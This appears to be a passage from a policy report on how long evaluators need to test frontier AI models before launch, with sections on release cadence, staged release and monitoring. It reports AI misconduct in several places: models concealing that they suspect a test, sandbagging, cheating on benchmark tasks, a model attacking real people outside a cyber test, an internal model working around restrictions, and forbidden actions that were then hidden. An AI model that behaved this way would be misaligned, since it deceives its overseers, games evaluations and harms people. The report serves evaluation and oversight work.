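A model can also suspect that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports the UK institute's results for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Although the model usually recognized evaluations, an evaluator who spent an extra week reading its reasoning might find little sign of this.

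### Why more runs may not help

A simple calculation shows how much evaluation awareness could matter. Let q be the chance that a model misbehaves in a run when it does not suspect a test, and let a be the share of runs in which it does suspect one. In the worst case, it never misbehaves when it suspects a test. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is then:

P(none) = (1 − q(1 − a))ⁿ

If q is 1% and the model never suspects a test, 300 runs leave about a 5% chance of missing the problem. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, that chance rises to 89%. Doubling the runs to 600 would lower it only to 79%, while reducing suspicion to 50% of runs would lower it to 22% with the original 300. In this example, a test that arouses less suspicion helps far more than doubling the testing time. Repeating the same test cannot rule out that Mythos 5.2 behaves like the worst case, though AISI's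 figure does not show that it does.

Bad behaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside an AISI cyber test through software they maintained. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

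Newer models behaved better in the same kind of test, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the competing explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Both predict good results, so running the test for another week would not distinguish between them. An evaluator would have to make the test harder to recognise or directly change the model's awareness of being evaluated.

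Apollo Research (2026) argues that this requires white-box access, which lets an evaluator alter the model's internal activity during a test, for example to weaken its sense that it is being tested, and see whether its behaviour changes. White-box access also helps when a model hides what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, researchers tried to get full performance from models that were deliberately doing badly. Changing the prompts did not work reliably. Training the model on a single correct example of the task worked reliably, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging.

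Reading a model's chain of thought may also become less useful, because more time to read the logs cannot recover reasoning that the model never wrote down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's work, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

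### When an extra week is worth most

An extra week helps most when it lets an evaluator finish or repeat a test that could change the developer's decision. The evaluator also needs tasks hard enough for the model to fail some of them, people to check the results, and a checkpoint close to the one the public will get. In the schedule described earlier, a test with seven-day runs takes 13 days, or 20 with a repeat, so extending the lead time from 14 days to 21 would leave time for the repeat.

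An extra week of testing can be of almost no use. If the model already solves every task, more runs will not show where it fails. If it behaves well only because it recognises the test, more runs will mostly show the same good behaviour. The week also adds little if the evaluator's staff are all working on another model, or if the developer has decided to launch regardless of the findings.

For the longest tasks, the value of an extra week of lead time depends on how long the lead time already is. A test with a 19-day run takes 25 days even without a repeat. Extending the lead time from 14 days to 21 would still leave the evaluator without a finished run, while extending it from 21 to 28 would give the evaluator the result with three days to spare.

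## When new models arrive faster than tests finish

An evaluator can finish testing a model after it launches, or even after its successor does. Let L be the lead time, T the testing time and C the release interval, all in days. If the evaluator gets the model on day 0, the developer launches it on day L and its successor on day L + C. The evaluator has a result on day T.

| Condition | When the result arrives |
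| --- | --- |
| T ≤ L | By launch day |
| L < T ≤ L + C | After launch, while the model is still current |
| T > L + C | After the successor's launch |

With L = 14 and C = 69, the model comes out on day 14 and its successor on day 83. A 21-day test finishes 7 days after the model's launch, and a 90-day test finishes 7 days after the successor's. To finish by the model's launch, the 21-day test would need 7 more days of lead time and the 90-day test would need 76 more.

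Late results still have some use because people keep using old models. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the company removed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from its model menu on 16 January 2026, 53 days after it launched Opus 4.5. If an evaluator had found a fault in Opus 4.1 a week after Opus 4.5 launched, Anthropic could still have protected the people using the older model.

### Delays and backlogs

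A longer lead time delays every launch but doesn't have to reduce the number of launches. Suppose a developer has a new model ready for testing every 69 days, on days 0, 69 and 138. With a lead time of 14 days, it launches them on days 14, 83 and 152. With 28 days, it launches them on days 28, 97 and 166. Each model comes out two weeks later, but the launches are still 69 days apart. The spacing stays the same even if the lead time is longer than 69 days, although the evaluator then receives the second model before the public has the first.

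Claude Mythos 5.2 is a partial example. METR had a snapshot at least 47 days before launch, but Anthropic launched the model only 69 days after Mythos 5.1. The previous interval between releases was 84 days, with a shorter known access period. However, Anthropic chose this schedule itself and did not have to freeze the model.

Evaluators need enough people to run overlapping tests. A single team that spends 90 days on each model and receives a new one every 69 days falls another 21 days behind with each model, so it starts testing the fifth model 84 days after receiving it. A second team removes this backlog, because each team then receives a new model only every 138 days. But each test still takes 90 days, so its results arrive a week after the successor's launch. Adding people produces earlier results only if it shortens the test itself, for example by speeding up log review.

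### How often new models arrive

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently replaced their leading models every six to twelve weeks. The table uses the launch dates in Anthropic's release notes, the date on Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.2, and the dates of OpenAI's system cards. It gives only months for Google's models.

| Developer | Model | Successor | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 73 |
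| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 (16 April) | 70 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 (28 May) | 42 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 (24 July) | 57 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 June) | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | 84 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) | 69 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 (5 March) | GPT-5.5 (23 April) | 49 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 (9 July) | 77 |
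| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | About 90 |

OpenAI went from GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, to GPT-5.6 in 336 days. That was six new versions, or one every 56 days on average, though one of them, GPT-5.3-Codex, was a specialised coding model.

These intervals depend on which model counts as the successor. Anthropic sells several lines at once, and its release notes list 11 model launches from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025 to Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. An evaluator testing all of them would have received a new model about every 34 days. Some models, such as the small and cheap Haiku 4.5, would probably not have needed a long test.

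Most of the tests described earlier, including METR's standard test and a four-week evaluation under the EU Code, would finish before the successor's launch. In the invented schedule used earlier, a test with a 19-day run takes 44 days if the evaluator repeats it once. With 14 days of lead time, it would end 30 days after its own model's launch. The shortest interval in the table is 42 days, so the test would still end before the successor's launch. A second repeat would bring the total to 63 days, and the test would end after that launch. At recent release intervals, a test is much more likely to finish after its own model's launch than after the next model's. The exceptions are tests that have to wait in a queue and tests that need new tasks written first.

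The models also improve between launches. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate that time horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. At that rate, a model launched C days after its predecessor has an expected time horizon 2^(C/129) times as long. That is 1.25 times for 42 days, 1.45 times for 69 days and 1.57 times for 84 days.

Such steps are smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurements, which for Claude Opus 4.5 reached 2.3 times the estimate. However, METR points out that its errors are highly correlated between models, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. If the tasks make one model look too capable, they will probably do the same for its successor. An evaluator can therefore be more confident that a new model improves on the old one than about the time horizon of either.

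### The models METR had not measured

On 8 May 2026, METR's time horizons page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. METR has limited capacity, may skip some releases entirely, and prioritizes measurements that people use to assess the risks of autonomous AI.

In May the gaps were not yet unusual. Opus 4.7 had been out for 22 days and GPT-5.5 for 15. METR had taken 15 days from launch to publish its estimate for Opus 4.6, 25 for Opus 4.5 and 36 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 only 13 days after the GPT-5.4 estimate came out. Gemini 3 Pro launched in November 2025 but did not appear on the page until 3 February 2026, and Google launched its successor that month.

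Metavert reports that the same three models still had no time horizon in October. By then, Anthropic had launched Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6. If METR measures Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 now, the result will fall in the last row of the first table.

METR publishes a figure only when it considers its estimate reliable, and a model near the 16-hour ceiling could remain without one however long METR tested it. The speed of testing may therefore not be the main reason a model has no published figure.

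### Carrying a result over to the next version

Evaluators can save time by building on what they know about the previous version, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's conclusion about GPT-5 covered "incremental" development. It defined this as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, without meaningful changes to the model's architecture or to what it could do in the world that would affect the risk. METR then had to check whether the new model met this definition.

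METR measured the time horizon again, compared other benchmark scores and read samples of the model's reasoning. It also relied on OpenAI's assurances, for example that training had not directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that the company had shared any technique known to drastically improve performance. METR did not independently verify these statements. If they were wrong, METR might have missed a change that its tests did not measure.

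Because its tests were ready, METR lost much less time when a problem came up than an evaluator still writing tasks would have. On 12 November 2025, eight days after METR got its first checkpoint, OpenAI told it that a bug might have affected the final checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its evaluations. METR shared a preliminary report two days later.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did about as well as GPT-5 on very long tasks. METR tested it on two software projects, a program that tells users when and where to stargaze and a text-based adventure game. METR estimated that each would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each project, just like GPT-5, though it got notably further in one stargazing attempt. Three of the five attempts at each project used an early checkpoint. The sample is small, but the result fits the modest rise in time horizon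 between the two models.

METR also noticed that its definition was circular. To find out whether an improvement is small enough for the old result to apply, an evaluator has to measure the new model, which is much of the work that reusing that result is supposed to save. METR therefore decided to define the limits by inputs, such as calendar time or growth in computing power. A developer can report these before anyone tests the model, but a better training method could produce a large improvement from the same inputs.

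Small steps can also add up to use the whole margin. Two release intervals of 69 days come to 138 days, slightly longer than METR's estimated doubling time. If an evaluator's conclusion about one model allowed for one doubling, it would probably cover the next model but not the one after. The evaluator should therefore compare each new model with the last one it tested fully, rather than with the model's immediate predecessor.

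### Testing only large jumps

Evaluators can also save time by reserving the long tests for models that differ most from their predecessors. The EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe" models follows this idea. If a new model arrived every 69 days and an evaluator fully tested every second one, one team would have 138 days for each, enough for a 90-day test. That would solve the backlog, but with a 14-day lead time, each result would still come 76 days after launch.

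The evaluator has to know in advance which jumps are large, and version numbers are a poor guide. GPT-5.6 Sol was only one step after GPT-5.5, but METR could not estimate a reliable time horizon for it because it cheated. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success raised the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, which would not have changed METR's conclusions.

METR's published figures do not include GPT-5.5, so nobody can tell from them when this change began. Some of the change may have come earlier. gentic.news reported that GPT-5.4's apparent top score came from exploiting a loophole in the test. The wording of the tests may also account for part of the difference.

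Anthropic's recent models also suggest that a small version step can matter for long tasks. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Fable 5 in the speedrun that METR used. Anthropic says that before launch, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Anthropic does not say in the announcement whether the 5.1 models could have done the same, so these examples are weaker evidence than a test of both versions on the same tasks.

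Evaluators could use a short screening test to decide which new versions need the full test. They could give every version a few long tasks, measure how well it performs and how often it cheats, and run the full test if either result differs clearly from those of earlier versions. This screening would probably have flagged GPT-5.6 Sol. It would be less likely to catch a rare behaviour or a model that had learned to cheat without leaving obvious signs.

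### Forecasting a ceiling

An evaluator can also estimate the most capable model a developer is likely to have within a certain period, and judge whether even that model would be dangerous. The conclusion then covers models that do not exist yet. METR did this in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, looking six months ahead. At the recent pace of releases, that period covers two or three new models.

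METR resampled its data many times, as it does for its error bars. Each sample gave a possible time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a possible growth rate for OpenAI's models. METR then projected that growth forward from 60 days before the model's release, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use by then. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projected time horizons.

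For a single sample, the calculation is roughly:

H(t) = h × 2^((t + 60)/d)

Here h is the estimated time horizon, d is the doubling time in days, and t is the number of days after release. Starting from METR's central estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, the projected horizon 150 days later, in April 2026, is about 5 hours with a doubling time of seven months and about 9 hours with one of four months. METR's 97.5th percentile was higher, at 13 hours 25 minutes, because it included samples with both a better model and faster growth.

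METR believed that most reasonable extrapolations would stay below 20 hours. It considered this too low for a model to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or to acquire and defend the resources it would need to survive on its own. One reason was that AI agents tend to do worse in real settings than on benchmarks. METR had seen agents solve hour-long programming problems but make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

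For OpenAI's models, later results are consistent with the forecast but do not confirm it. METR's standard figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, slightly after the six months had ended, was 11.3 hours. That is below the ceiling, but the cheating makes the figure unreliable. The forecast's ceiling was also close to the limit of what the tasks available in November 2025 could measure. METR had calculated that even an imaginary agent with the best result of any agent on each task would have a time horizon of only about 10 hours.

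The ceiling would have been too low for the industry as a whole. METR tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated that its time horizon was at least 16 hours. That was above the worst case METR had forecast for OpenAI in April, though the model's true horizon may have been lower. A regulator that wants a ceiling for every developer needs a separate forecast for each, or a single forecast based on the fastest developer.

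A bigger risk is that progress speeds up. METR assumed in its forecast that there would be no exceptional breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power, and it had been making such projections for only about eight months. Cotra published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January and by February had found those for software engineering much too conservative.

METR's later assessment of Anthropic gives more reason for caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also concerns Anthropic and a broad index of benchmark scores, so it does not mean that OpenAI's time horizons doubled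 twice as fast. If they had, changing the doubling time in the simplified calculation above from four months to two would give about 29 hours, which exceeds METR's 20-hour limit.

The doubling time may be biased. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger experts had worked on the harder tasks. If they had, the recorded human times for those tasks would be too short, and AI's true progress would be faster than the trend suggests.

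### Shorter and automated tests

If results on short tasks reliably predicted results on long ones, an evaluator could skip the long tasks and finish before launch. One way to make the prediction is METR's formula, in which a model with a 50% time horizon of h should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of length h × 4^(−1/β), where β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, METR measured 26 minutes at 80% and 137 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 5.3. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the ratio was 5.4. If a later model succeeded on 80% of three-hour tasks, a ratio of 5.4 would put its 50% time horizon at about 16 hours.

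METR used a ratio of about 4 in its six-month forecast, which would put the same model at 12 hours. The prediction also assumes that difficulty keeps rising in the same way on tasks that nobody has run. Results from the flat stretch that Fithian found between two and 30 minutes provide little evidence about longer tasks. Fithian recommends reading time horizons alongside plots for checking the method's assumptions, especially when benchmarks add longer tasks.

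Short tests can also miss behaviour that appears only in long runs. Metavert cites a finding that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours in METR's January 2026 collection. An evaluator could use short tasks to predict behaviour in long runs and check the prediction with a few long tasks, but would still have to wait for those to finish.

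Automation can shorten the work around those runs. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitor based on GPT-5 checked 385 runs for cheating and flagged 27, so people had far fewer runs to review. They confirmed cheating in 14. The monitor caught 95% of known examples of cheating by other models, which is good enough when a model rarely cheats. But if a model cheated in 100 runs, a monitor with the same accuracy would miss about five, and a few mistakes on the longest tasks could change the estimate considerably.

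Writing the tests is harder to automate, as METR found with the AI-designed evaluations in its November update. A reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat* mentions the possibility of having AI models estimate how long a task would take a person, after calibrating them on tasks with known times. Evaluators would then not have to pay experts to complete every new task. In the same discussion, METR employee LawrenceC wrote that models seemed to have partly mastered MirrorCode while its makers were still developing it. Faster task-writing could therefore help more than faster scoring.

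Newer models may shorten the runs. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 generate output up to 30% faster than the 5.1 versions. At best, this would cut a 19-day run to a little under 15 days, if the model spent the whole run generating output rather than waiting for other programs. Developers could also let evaluators use a faster mode, if it does not change the model's performance.

### A minimum release interval

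A rule could instead set a minimum time between launches. For a model's test result to be ready when its successor launches, that interval must be at least T − L, which is 76 days with 90 days of testing and 14 days of lead time. Under that minimum, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would have come out one week later than they did, and Opus 4.8 almost five weeks later.

Unlike a longer lead time, this rule can reduce the number of launches. A developer that launched a model every 42 days could make eight or nine launches a year, compared with four or five if it launched every 76 days. Even with the rule, the public would use the model under test for up to 76 days before the evaluator finished.

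The rule would have to define what counts as a successor. Anthropic launched Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 within 57 days. A minimum interval for each product line would allow most of these launches, and a developer could avoid it by starting a new line. A single interval for the whole company would be harder to avoid, but it might delay a small, cheap model because a frontier model had launched the month before.

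Longer intervals between releases could also widen the capability gap between successive models, because development would continue in the meantime. If time horizons double every 129 days, a model released 69 days after its predecessor would have an expected time horizon 1.45 times as long, and one released after 138 days would have one 2.1 times as long. Evaluators would have more time for each model but could carry over less of their work from the previous one. The developer could keep using the new model internally while the public waited.

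Some new versions are safer than the ones they replace, so the rule would need an exception for repairs. That would give developers a reason to describe ordinary upgrades as repairs. A narrower exception could let them change the safeguards at any time but make them wait before releasing a more capable model.

None of the rules and proposals described earlier sets a minimum interval, although some people have called for a slower pace of development or for safety reports at fixed dates. A more flexible rule could let the developer launch a successor once the evaluator had finished with the current model or 76 days had passed, whichever came first. A developer that provided good access and quick technical help could then launch sooner, and a slow evaluator could not delay the next model indefinitely.

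## Limited release as a period of testing

A developer can also give evaluators more time by releasing a model in stages, so that they can keep testing it while the first users work with it. The developer can switch off the most dangerous functions, monitor what the model does, and withdraw access if something goes wrong.

Suppose an evaluator gets the model A days before the first users do, and the limited release lasts S days. The lead time, which runs until the public launch, is then A + S. With A = 14 and S = 13, the evaluator has 27 days. In the schedule used earlier, that is enough for one 19-day run, which takes 25 days with set-up and review. But the evaluator must keep its access during the limited release, and the developer must not change the model much before the launch.

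### From GPT-2's weights to access through an interface

In 2019, OpenAI used the term "staged release" for the way it published GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use for disinformation and spam. It released the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in four steps over nine months, which let outsiders study the weaker versions while OpenAI held back the strongest. The smallest version, with 124 million weights, came out in February. A 355-million version followed in May, together with sample texts from all four versions, so that researchers could train people and software to recognise machine-written text. OpenAI released the 774-million version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

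OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control, and users access the models through an interface. As a result, "staged release" has become a vaguer term that covers almost any limited initial release a developer uses to find and fix problems, such as a period when the first users cannot fine-tune the model.

A developer could also withhold powerful scaffolds, which a model needs to work on a task for days. Users normally build their own scaffolds, and a developer can't easily stop them. But the developer can withhold a scaffold it has trained the model to use, cap the rate of use, or offer the model only inside a finished product.

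Staged release is arguably unnecessary when a new model is only slightly better than the last one, because the change is already small. It would also be unnecessary for a developer that tested its models thoroughly, allowed for errors in those tests and reliably blocked misuse. Stages become more useful if developers do these things badly, or if models are so close to a dangerous level that even a small improvement could make a catastrophe possible.

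A model that is only slightly more capable than its predecessor can still have a new weakness that only wider testing would find. A developer that skips staged release therefore needs to be confident both that the gain in capability is small and that the model has no such weakness. It has also become less safe to assume that each release is a small step. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview a larger jump than most of its earlier releases, and OpenAI described GPT-5.6 as a step change in capabilities.

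### OpenAI's long-running model

The smallest group that can receive a model first is the developer's own staff. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods, and at first allowed only limited, monitored use inside the company.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached a restriction, but the long-horizon model often kept looking for a way around it. Sometimes each step looked acceptable, but the sequence led to something OpenAI would not have approved.

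OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained this model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows a whole run instead of judging one action at a time. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

Before allowing limited internal use again, OpenAI replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. By 20 July, several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

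The replay is fairly weak evidence about failures nobody has seen yet, because OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to the same incidents it replayed. The weeks of renewed use are better evidence, although OpenAI gives no figures for how much work the model did during them.

The developer got all of the extra time. OpenAI mentions no external evaluator in its account, and it alone decided when the model was ready to return. It did develop long-horizon tests, because it wanted the new evaluations to last as long as real work does. One of the original failures had occurred in a capability test, the NanoGPT Speedrun. The model spent an hour finding a way past a restriction, so a 30-minute test would have missed the failure.

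### Who had Claude Mythos Preview, and for how long

Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour. On 7 April, the company announced the limited release to outside organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and reports that more than 40 other organisations had access. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks before the announcement. On 2 June, Anthropic announced an expansion to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

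The partners learned a great deal about their own software. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports a total of more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities after about a month. Fixing them took much longer than finding them. Of 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to the maintainers of open-source software, 75 had a patch, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

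*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the restriction to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, in which the company publicised a danger while withholding the model. It accepts that Anthropic's caution may be justified. The flaws that partners found are much more concrete evidence of danger than OpenAI had for GPT-2, and defenders needed time to fix them before attackers had a similar model.

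External evaluators benefited less from the period than the partners did. METR and Epoch AI tested the model before the limited release, METR during a short window in March. In another outside test, the model rediscovered four of five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to think of, test and implement these insights.

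This was a long-horizon test, but it ran out of time. Anthropic describes the outside evaluations of AI research as "severely time constrained" because the tasks take so long to run. The model missed the fifth insight partly for lack of time, and partly because it judged its own ideas poorly and tested them too little. The evaluators could have repeated the task after 7 April without delaying anyone, but the published account covers only the shorter test.

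Some long cyber tests did benefit from the extra time. Before the limited release, an external tester found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network but not one on an industrial control system. The tester had capped the number of tokens, and the model was still improving when it reached the cap. By late May, the UK institute had reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. If these were the same two simulations, the result changed over the extra weeks, but time may not be the only reason, because the institute may also have used a larger token budget or a later checkpoint.

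On 2 June, eight weeks after the programme began, Anthropic listed safety testers among the groups it would prioritise in future expansions. They were competing for places with infrastructure companies and the maintainers of important open-source code.

### From Mythos Preview to a public model

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. On 9 June, 63 days after announcing the limited release, it launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. The two are the same new model with different safeguards, as are the later 5.1 pair. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to look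 for attacks spread over many requests.

During the 63 days, evaluators therefore gained experience with a similar model, not the one the public received. They also learned little about the public safeguards. Anthropic monitored the partners' use of Mythos Preview but did not block their requests, because defenders need to study attacks. It planned to try out its new safeguards on a less capable Opus model.

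Anthropic says governments, private testers and its own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, but the UK institute made progress towards one in what Anthropic calls a "brief initial testing window". Even after two months of restricted access to the older model, the institute had not had long to test the final product.

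The US directive described earlier came three days after the launch. It covered foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it received the order at 5:21 pm and announced the withdrawal the same day. Mythos 5 returned first, reportedly to more than 100 American institutions (Engadget, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). Fable 5 was back worldwide by 1 July.

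Anthropic kept separate public and restricted versions for the 5.1 models in September. In October, it replaced the Glasswing arrangement with a programme of three access levels, for which security professionals can apply. Limited release had changed from a temporary stage into a lasting difference between groups of users. That may be sensible for cybersecurity, where the same ability helps attackers and defenders, but a restriction without an end date sets no deadline for finishing the tests.

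### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

In June 2026, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI had wanted a wider initial release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An Axios source said the offices made the request because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those of Mythos. The agencies were still designing the voluntary testing framework that the June executive order had called for.

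On 26 June, OpenAI gave about 20 companies access through its programming interface and its coding product Codex, but not through ChatGPT. Accounts of the government's role differ. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving customers one by one. In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Shortly before the wider launch, a White House official denied that the government had given or needed to give permission, and said such decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

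The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, which gave government evaluators more time. During those days, CAISI ran additional tests and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Private evaluators also gained time for testing. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that outside experts would continue to attack the safeguards during the preview, and SecureBio tested them in that period. OpenAI also wanted to learn from customers how often the safeguards blocked legitimate work. Evaluators cannot easily measure this themselves because they would have to guess what ordinary users will ask for.

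None of these published accounts mentions a test with runs lasting several days. In the hypothetical schedule, 13 days is exactly enough for seven-day runs if nothing goes wrong. METR might have used the time to fix its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, if it still had access and available staff. The arrangement did not provide for this because the government was concerned with security.

OpenAI objected to making such previews the norm, because they keep the best tools from users, companies and people who defend computer systems. This is a drawback, but a smaller one than under a complete delay, since some customers could use the model. But a complete delay would treat all customers alike. If the government has a say in who gets access first, a 13-day head start could also become a favour to particular companies.

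### Real use and designed tests

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release are necessary but should not be the main means of control. It recommends relying more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether a model may stay in use. Its main evidence is Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, which found no sign that the model pursued harmful goals of its own. The most worrying behaviour emerged later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, and changed the model's training several times in response.

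Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed this behaviour. Its automated tests have trouble imitating very long work sessions realistically. A small group of testers also cannot try as many kinds of work as a whole company, and the short deadline led them to focus on the most blatant failures. More days would help testers look beyond blatant failures and, to some extent, try more kinds of work, but running the automated tests more often would not make them more realistic.

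The worst behaviours were also rare. Fewer than one in 100,000 interactions involved an early version doing something it apparently recognised as forbidden and then trying to hide it. If each test run were as likely to contain such an incident as an ordinary interaction, an evaluator with 1,000 runs would have at most about a 1% chance of seeing one, and would need at least 300,000 runs for a 95% chance. A company whose staff use a model all day can reach that many interactions through ordinary use.

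However, OpenAI and Anthropic both made their discoveries through internal use, not through a limited release to customers. Anthropic's small pilot with outside partners brought no reports of serious incidents of this kind. The partners may have seen fewer problems because they had fewer sessions, narrower tasks or a better version of the model. They may also have missed some. A limited release reveals rare failures only if someone reads the records, and customers with confidential data may not want the developer to read them, let alone an external evaluator.

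Users can also overestimate a model. In the first weeks of internal use, some staff at Anthropic believed that Mythos Preview had independently made major contributions to research. When the company checked, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or that the model had reliably carried out a person's idea. Outside security firms and Anthropic also had to check the flaws that the model found in open-source software. Of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious, 91% were real but only 62% were serious.

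Designed tests are much better than real use at answering a specific question. Evaluators can give two models the same task, change one condition and measure the difference. They can also test whether a model would help with an attack, which honest partners have no reason to try. It is hard to estimate a time horizon from real use, because nobody has timed a person on the same work and users choose tasks they expect the model to manage.

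The two methods work best in sequence. OpenAI turned incidents from real use into tests, and says that improving on those tests made the model safer in later use. As part of its 24-hour review, Anthropic replayed a week of real requests from its staff with the new model. External evaluators could do the same if developers gave them records of failures with confidential details removed. This would be especially valuable for long tasks, because realistic work that lasts for days takes a lot of work to invent.

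### Why developers cannot stage downloadable weights in the same way

These forms of control depend on the developer's servers. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 within hours because every user reached it through systems that Anthropic or its partners ran. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot delete their copies, limit how those copies are used or watch for misuse. Users can also remove the model's safeguards by training it further. The European Commission can order a recall, which would stop official downloads but would not retrieve the copies that people already had.

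A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can still release the model in stages. It can offer the model through an interface for some months and publish the weights only when testing is complete, or it can publish smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. But each release of weights is permanent. If OpenAI had found a serious danger in the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in September 2019, it could have held back the full model, but it could not have recalled the version it had published in August.

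Publishing a model's weights gives outside evaluators unlimited testing time and the deepest possible access, with no usage cap and no risk that the developer changes the model halfway through a test. If they find a danger, they can warn people and help them prepare, but nobody can withdraw the model. The argument for finishing long tests before launch is therefore stronger for open-weight models than for those that stay on a developer's servers.

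Downloadable models also limit how long staging can keep a dangerous ability out of general use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. If one of them published the weights of such a model after six months, a year-long restriction on Mythos would protect the public for only half that time.

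## Testing during development instead of before launch

Even a long lead time starts only when the developer hands over a model it is preparing to sell. By then, the company's staff may have used the model for weeks, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's did with its long-running model. An evaluator working inside the company can start earlier and continue after the launch.

### Risks that start inside the company

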